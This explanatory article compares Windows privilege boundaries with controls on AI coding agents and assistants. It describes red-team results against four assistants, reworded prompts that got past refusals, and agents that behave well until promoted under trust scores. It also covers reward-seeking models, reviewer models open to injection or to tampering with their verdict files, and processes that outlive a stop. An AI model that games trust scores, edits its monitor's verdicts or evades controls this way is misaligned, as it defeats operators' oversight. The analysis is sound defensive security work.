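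Resuming a session did not restore its permission mode, so a user who had chosen bypass would have to choose it again. The agents' notes were less well controlled, because anything an agent wrote in its memory file was loaded as instructions in the next session, and deleting the file left a copy of the text in the transcript.

These tests ran in Linux containers, so they didn't cover the separate accounts that Codex uses on Windows. They also ran without an interactive screen, so nobody was there to answer an approval prompt. The results are specific to those versions, and some may already be out of date because Li and colleagues notified the vendors.

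### Four assistants under attack

Coding agents are the more tightly controlled kind. Pirch and colleagues studied general assistants, which run on the user's own machine, read messages, use online accounts, and can add to their abilities by installing skills, packages of instructions that may include programs. They picked four:

- OpenClaw, the original.
- IronClaw, a version rewritten for security.
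- Nanobot, whose core loop is under 6,000 lines of code.
- NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a container.

The attacker in their threat model has no direct access to the computer, but can message the agent as one of several people allowed to talk to it, or get it to use a malicious skill, file or website. The attacker also knows the agent's source code and default settings. The agent's model counts as untrusted.

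They ran each agent on Linux in a virtual machine that they reset before every test. They judged the results with monitoring programs in the Linux kernel, where the agent could not interfere with them, rather than by the agent's replies. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. For each agent, the table gives the number of successful attacks out of the number that applied to it.

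| Protection under test | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which tools and code run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox around the computer and settings | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
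| Protection of logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The sandbox results are the study's best evidence for the comparison with operating systems. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default, and every attack in this category worked, including one that replaced part of the agent's own code. Against the three agents with a sandbox, only two of 15 attempts succeeded. One changed IronClaw's configuration, and the other extracted NemoClaw's standing instructions. Pirch and colleagues attribute both to minor mistakes.

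A sandbox around the agent does not separate the people and skills inside it from one another. All four agents revealed one user's secret to another because the runtime did not isolate the users' sessions. This matters less on a computer that only Alice uses than in an office where colleagues share an agent.

All the agents also sent messages to people who had not contacted them. NemoClaw had the best network filter and was the only one to block an arbitrary web address, but it has to leave the messaging service open, so the filter allowed the unwanted message through.

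OpenClaw's security audit failed for a simpler reason. It searched code for only one way of writing a dangerous instruction and missed the others. A log that the agent can only add to would have prevented some of the other failures, and Linux has long offered such files. Pirch and colleagues also recommend tools that a skill can't replace, a separate session and workspace for each user, and a single network policy covering every route out of the machine. They point out that each of the four agents has adopted some known protections but none has them all, so combining existing protections would help without new research. Separating trusted from untrusted text inside the model's context is harder, and they found no reliable existing technique for it.

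Pirch and colleagues ran their main tests with Qwen3.5, an open model. When they used GPT-5.5 instead, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to five for OpenClaw but only from seven to six for IronClaw. OpenClaw had gained no new boundary, so the model's refusals must account for most of the improvement. This complicates the paper's conclusion that the choice of model made little difference to many of the attacks.

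Those refusals may be easy to overcome. The researchers reworded some prompts for the tests on IronClaw, and nearly all the attacks worked again. To save money, they did not do the same for OpenClaw, so its score of five is probably too low. A better model makes OpenClaw harder to misuse but leaves its settings as exposed as before.

The study used recommended default settings wherever it could. A careful administrator could do better, but most people who install an assistant are less careful. The totals are also a poor guide to which agent is safest overall, because the researchers chose attacks to test particular protections. Seven of the 16 attacks succeeded against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot, but four did not apply to IronClaw because it lacked the targeted feature.

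### Control by control

The table below summarizes what the designs and tests show about each privileged control. "Codex on Windows" means the stronger sandbox with separate accounts, and "Codex CLI" means the version that Li and colleagues tested on Linux.

| Control | Product | Where it is | What keeps the agent from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission settings | Codex on Windows | The .codex folder and the user's own files | The NT kernel's checks on tokens and access lists |
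| | Claude Code, Codex CLI | The user's own files | An approval prompt or a kernel sandbox; nothing in bypass mode |
| | Gemini CLI | The user's own files | Nothing in edits or bypass mode |
| | MXC | A policy outside the container | The container, by default based on AppContainer |
| | OpenClaw, IronClaw | A configuration file | Nothing that stopped the attack |
| | NemoClaw | The container image | Restrictions on the container |
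| Credentials | Codex on Windows | Sandbox passwords, encrypted in a protected place | Access lists, though the user's other keys may be readable |
| | The three command-line agents | Configuration files and the settings passed to each process | Nothing, between processes of the same user |
| | NemoClaw | Outside the agent's direct reach | The container and a gateway |
| Logs | Claude Code, Codex CLI | A transcript in the user's own files | Nothing in bypass mode |
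| | OpenClaw, IronClaw, NemoClaw | Log files on the agent's machine | Nothing that stopped the attack |
| Monitor | Codex CLI | A reviewing model, with its verdict in a file | Nothing protects the file in some modes |
| Stop switch | Codex CLI | The harness | The stop signal reached the running process |
| | Claude Code | The harness | A process could outlive a reported stop |
| | Gemini CLI | No stop tool for background tasks | Not applicable |

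Logs have the weakest protection in the table, although they should be among the easiest controls to move out of an agent's reach. A harness has to write to its log, but the commands it runs almost never do. Codex on Windows already separates the two by running its harness and its commands under different accounts. A transcript in the user's profile is outside the workspace, so sandboxed commands can't write to it. In full access mode they can, and the only reliable copy would be one on another machine or under an account whose files the user can't write to.

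## Who may raise an agent's privileges

When Alice switches Codex to full access mode, her agent can write to files that the sandbox used to protect. The sandbox hasn't failed, because she had the right to make the change. Any practical system needs a way to grant more access, so someone may still let an agent past a boundary it can't break through. In one of Jing's tests, the agent responded to a refusal by asking for wider access. Windows and agent systems differ on who may grant it.

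### Entry to ring 0 by an administrator's decision

A program never gets into ring 0 by running reliably. A word processor that has run for ten years without a fault still runs in ring 3. New code normally enters ring 0 when an administrator installs a driver. Windows checks the driver's signature but not the administrator's reason for installing it.

Administrators can also switch protections off. In October 2026 Microsoft began turning on memory integrity, which lets only trusted code run in the kernel, on many more computers. But it will leave the feature off wherever someone has explicitly disabled it, according to Microsoft's *Expanding memory integrity protection across Windows devices*.

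Because of this power, Microsoft counts administrators as part of the trusted computing base and does not treat the line between them and the kernel as a security boundary. People still report the power as a flaw. Raymond Chen (2026), in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, describes a report that an attacker could disable two security features by changing entries in the registry, the Windows database of settings. Those entries exist to define the security policy, and only an administrator can change them. Chen compares the report to calling a lock insecure because the door opens from the inside.

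Chen adds that when a film hero sneaks in and turns off the enemy's shields, the flaw is in whatever was supposed to protect the switch. Likewise, if an agent with administrator rights turns off its monitor, the monitor may have been sound, and the mistake was giving the agent those rights.

A narrower administrative role may not be much safer than full administrator rights. Members of Windows' Hyper-V Administrators group can manage virtual machines without being full administrators, but Microsoft warns that the group is not meant to be a security boundary between its members and full administrators. An operator who adds an agent to the group so it can start virtual machines should assume the agent could take over the computer.

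Microsoft has started to promise some protections against administrators. In May 2026 it added to its servicing criteria a promise that an attacker with administrator rights should not be able to extract readable copies of cryptographic keys protected by virtualization-based security. A company could protect the key that signs an agent's logs this way, although an attacker who controlled the machine might still be able to use the key there.

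### User Account Control and Administrator Protection

On her home computer, Alice is probably an administrator herself. User Account Control (UAC) keeps her programs from having administrator rights all the time. When she logs on, Windows gives her two tokens, an ordinary one and one with full administrator rights. Most programs get the ordinary token, and a program usually gets the full one only after she approves a prompt.

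UAC is not a security boundary either. Microsoft lists it as defence in depth, meaning a feature that makes attacks harder but can't reliably stop them. By default, Microsoft does not issue a security update when someone finds a way around it. One weakness is that both tokens belong to the same user, so an ordinary program can change Alice's files and settings, and a program she later runs with the full token may rely on them.

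Microsoft set out to build something stronger with Administrator Protection. In January 2025 spoofy (2025), in *Evolving the Windows User Model*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, gave the main aim as a strong security boundary between programs with administrator rights and programs without them. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) describes how the feature works:

1. Alice logs on and receives a token without administrator rights.
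2. When a program needs those rights, Windows asks her to authorise it through Windows Hello, for example with her fingerprint.
3. Windows creates an administrator token under a hidden account that has its own profile, separate from Alice's files and settings.
4. The program receives the token, and Windows destroys it when the program ends.

The hidden account addresses UAC's weakness because Alice's ordinary programs no longer share a profile with programs that have administrator rights. Windows also ends UAC's practice of giving some programs those rights automatically.

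Microsoft began rolling the feature out on 27 August 2026, switched off by default. The release note, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), states that the feature is "not classified as a formal security boundary". Microsoft's documentation makes a stronger claim, that nobody can tamper with an elevated session without proper authorisation. The release note is the better guide to what Microsoft has committed to fix, so a company that relies on the feature can't count on an update if someone finds a way around it.

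The design would still be useful for agents. An agent running as Alice could start an installer but couldn't supply her fingerprint to approve it, and the installer's rights would end when the installer closed. But the approval covers everything the process does. If Alice approves a terminal window and then runs her agent in it, every command the agent starts could have administrator rights until she closes the window.

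Administrator Protection doesn't yet work on Windows Server or on Microsoft's cloud PCs, where many companies might want to run agents. For cloud PCs, Microsoft advises making people standard users, who have no administrator rights to approve. A standard account is probably the best choice for most agents anyway.

The August update also included a preview feature that helps distinguish an agent's requests from its user's. An authorised component can put an agent identifier in a process's token. Windows protects the identifier and copies it to any process the first one starts. When a process with an agent identifier signs in to an online account through the Windows account manager, the sign-in request includes the identifier. A company could use the identifier to prevent an agent from approving its own requests through Alice's account.

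### Promotion by trust score

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, takes a different approach from Windows, because an agent can gain privileges through its own behaviour. The toolkit borrows the names of the processor's rings and gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000. mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post on Microsoft's open-source blog, lists the default levels:

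| Toolkit ring | Trust score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 3, untrusted | Below 400 | Read only, inside a sandbox |
| 2, user | 400 to 699 | Use standard tools within its assigned scope |
| 1, supervisor | 700 to 899 | Coordinate other agents and use more powerful tools |
| 0, kernel | 900 or more | Use the whole system and modify policies |

New agents start in ring 3 and move to more privileged rings by earning trust. An agent's trust score gradually falls without further evidence of good behaviour. If more than 1% of an agent's actions violate policy, the toolkit restricts what it can do until its record improves. Each ring also has its own limits on memory, processor use, running time and request rate.

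The designers start from least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. A company usually knows little about a new agent, so if it had to fix the agent's permissions on the first day, it would probably give the agent too much access or too little to do its job. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* argues that dividing agents into trusted and untrusted "doesn't capture reality", because agents keep changing. Companies can change the thresholds, limits and number of rings.

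Windows does use reputation in some places. SmartScreen, for example, warns people about downloaded programs it doesn't recognise. But a good reputation only removes the warning and doesn't give the program a more powerful token. In the toolkit, by contrast, a good record can lead to the power to change the rules.

A trust score is much better at detecting careless agents than agents that behave well only until they are promoted. Suppose a company starts 100 agents in ring 3. Eighty are reliable, fifteen are careless and break a rule in 1% of their actions, and five behave perfectly until they have more power. The company promotes every agent that completes 300 actions without a violation. A careless agent has a 0.99^300, or about 5%, chance of doing this, so the company promotes, on average, fewer than one of the fifteen careless agents and all five of those waiting for more power.

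| Kind of agent | Share at the start | Expected share of those promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 80% | 93.3% |
| Careless | 15% | 0.9% |
| Patient | 5% | 5.8% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The trial period is useful because it removes nearly all the careless agents, but it leaves the patient ones as a slightly larger share of the rest. Extending it to 3,000 actions would not expose the patient agents if they kept behaving exactly like reliable ones.

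A reward-seeking model, as the late o3 checkpoint appeared to be, could behave well in ring 3 because good behaviour scores well there, then behave differently once the score no longer matters to it. This could happen even if the model isn't plotting anything. The o3 experiment didn't involve raising a model's privileges, so it can't show how often this would happen.

Prompt injection is a problem even for a well-behaved agent. An agent may reach ring 1 after months of honest work and read a hostile web page the next morning. Its score is based on how it responded to earlier text, but the page's author would be trying to exploit the permissions it has now. A score earned with one model also may not predict how another will behave, so a company that replaces the model should probably make the agent start again in ring 3.

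Attackers can also target the score. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists tampered trust signals and "trust laundering" as threats. It lists signed statements about trust as one defence, though a signature can show who vouched for an agent but not whether they were right to.

Demotion limits the damage in the less privileged rings, because an agent that misbehaves after reaching ring 2 can lose its new permissions. It is a much weaker remedy in ring 0, because an agent that can modify policies could remove the rule that would demote it. In Windows terms, such an agent has become an administrator and part of the trusted computing base.

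In May 2026, Microsoft's documentation for the toolkit still suggested a use for ring 0 in running agents, which was to confine calls that control physical machinery to that ring and require a person to approve them. That is stricter than requiring a score of 900. Companies can define their own rings, so they can also reserve policy changes for people and let agents rise only as far as ring 1 or 2. They would lose very little of what the designers wanted from gradual trust.

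### What the toolkit's rings rest on

All four of the toolkit's rings run in the processor's ring 3. Microsoft describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware (software that sits between an application and the services it uses), not kernel or hardware isolation. Microsoft recommends adding containers and network rules beneath the toolkit to catch escape attempts.

In a post, mosiddi compares an agent that attempts an operation above its ring to a user process that tries to access kernel memory. The comparison overstates the toolkit's strength, because the processor checks every memory access, while the toolkit checks only the actions that reach it. The toolkit usually connects to an agent through extension points in the agent's own framework, so code running in the same process might be able to alter or bypass it.

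A company can instead run the toolkit in a separate container beside the agent. The operating system then helps protect the toolkit, provided the agent can't modify that container or reach its tools any other way.

A developer can also connect the toolkit but forget to load any policies, in which case it allows every action and the dashboard may still label the agent "governed". NT's security reference monitor refuses access if it reaches the end of an access control list without finding permission. The toolkit has a strict mode that also denies by default, which Microsoft recommends for real deployments. In any mode, the toolkit denies an action if an error occurs while it is evaluating a policy.

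### People as approvers

Both UAC and the toolkit can leave the decision to a person. One sample policy in mosiddi's post requires two people to approve before an agent deletes a record, and gives them 30 minutes to respond. Two approvers help only if both review the request. Microsoft acknowledges in the threat model that people may make unsafe decisions under time pressure.

Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, its users had to either approve nearly every command or let it run commands without approval. Wiesen calls the first option "inefficient and pesky" and says the second reduced friction but also oversight. The first can reduce oversight too, because a user who has approved two hundred harmless commands in a morning may approve the next one without reading it.

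A company can't tell whether this has happened from the share of prompts that people approve. Suppose Alice receives 1,000 requests, of which two are harmful. If she approves everything without looking, her approval rate is 100%. If she reads each request and refuses the two harmful ones, it is 99.8%. The useful figure is the share of harmful requests she refuses, which the company could measure by planting fake harmful requests, much as many companies send staff fake phishing emails.

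A better remedy is to ask for approval less often. OpenAI says that the Codex sandbox reduces "approval fatigue" because the agent can read files, make edits and run routine commands inside the boundary without asking. The remaining prompts are more likely to concern something unusual. This is another reason to want a strong sandbox, since it makes more actions safe to run without anyone's review.

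Someone still has to decide which actions need an approval prompt. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own rules, under which common harmless commands can run outside the sandbox without approval, while Codex blocks certain dangerous ones or requires approval first. For connected tools, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex always requires approval for calls the tool labels destructive. If the tool's author omits the label, by mistake or on purpose, a destructive call might not trigger this prompt.

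An approval can also last too long. Li and colleagues point out that a permission the user grants once keeps applying to later actions, much as an agent may keep an email key after finishing the task that needed it. Administrator Protection avoids part of this problem by destroying the token when the program ends. Jing's system went further and tied each approval to the exact contents of the file the agent wanted to run.

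The prompt must also be out of the agent's reach, since an agent that could click "Approve" would not need to persuade anyone. Codex runs its sandboxed commands on a private Windows desktop by default, which OpenAI describes as a way to isolate the user interface. This should make it harder for a command to interfere with a prompt on Alice's screen. The private desktop can't help her judge the request, and she may know little about it beyond what the agent has told her. But people sometimes resist an agent's pressure, as the maintainer did with Mythos 5.

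### Models as approvers

A language model can read every request without tiring, so some vendors now use one as the approver. Claude Code has a monitor for its automatic mode, and Codex CLI has a reviewer. Li and colleagues tested both, using a script in place of the agent and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge its actions.

The first test checked what happens when the reviewing model fails. It replayed five kinds of failure to each product: a malformed reply, an empty one, a server error, a dropped connection, and no reply for 100 seconds. Both products blocked the action in all five cases, after one to three minutes of retries. An agent that managed to disconnect its reviewer in one of these ways would therefore gain nothing. But a user who repeatedly waits three minutes for a refusal may turn the reviewer off.

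They then sent harmless actions to the working reviewers.

| Reviewer | Harmless actions approved | Range compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 30 of 30 | 89% to 100% |
| Claude Code | 14 of 15 | 70% to 99% |

The ranges use the same Wilson method as before. Claude Code's monitor classified the one action it refused as "irreversible local destruction".

The results suggest that these reviewers seldom get in the way of ordinary work. They are not evidence that the reviewers would stop a dangerous action. Li and colleagues deliberately sent none, so a reviewer that approved everything would also have scored 30 out of 30.

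Such a reviewer may not stop a determined agent. Both reviewers read the text of the action, which the agent wrote. Codex CLI's reviewer also reads the agent's justification and the output of the agent's tools, so text from a hostile web page could reach the reviewer as well as the agent. If the reviewer and the agent use the same model, text that misleads one may well mislead the other. Leaving out the justification would remove one way to influence the reviewer, but also information it may need to recognise a legitimate request.

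Codex CLI also stores the reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent under review can write to. Li and colleagues did not test whether an agent could use this access to get a refused action through. A reviewer running under its own account could keep its verdicts in files that the agent's account can't write to.

A company can also limit what a mistaken approval can do. If fixed rules set the most an agent may do, and the reviewer can only refuse actions within those rules or refer them to a person, an agent that fools the reviewer still can't exceed the rules. Changing the rules would remain a job for an administrator, as installing a driver is in Windows.
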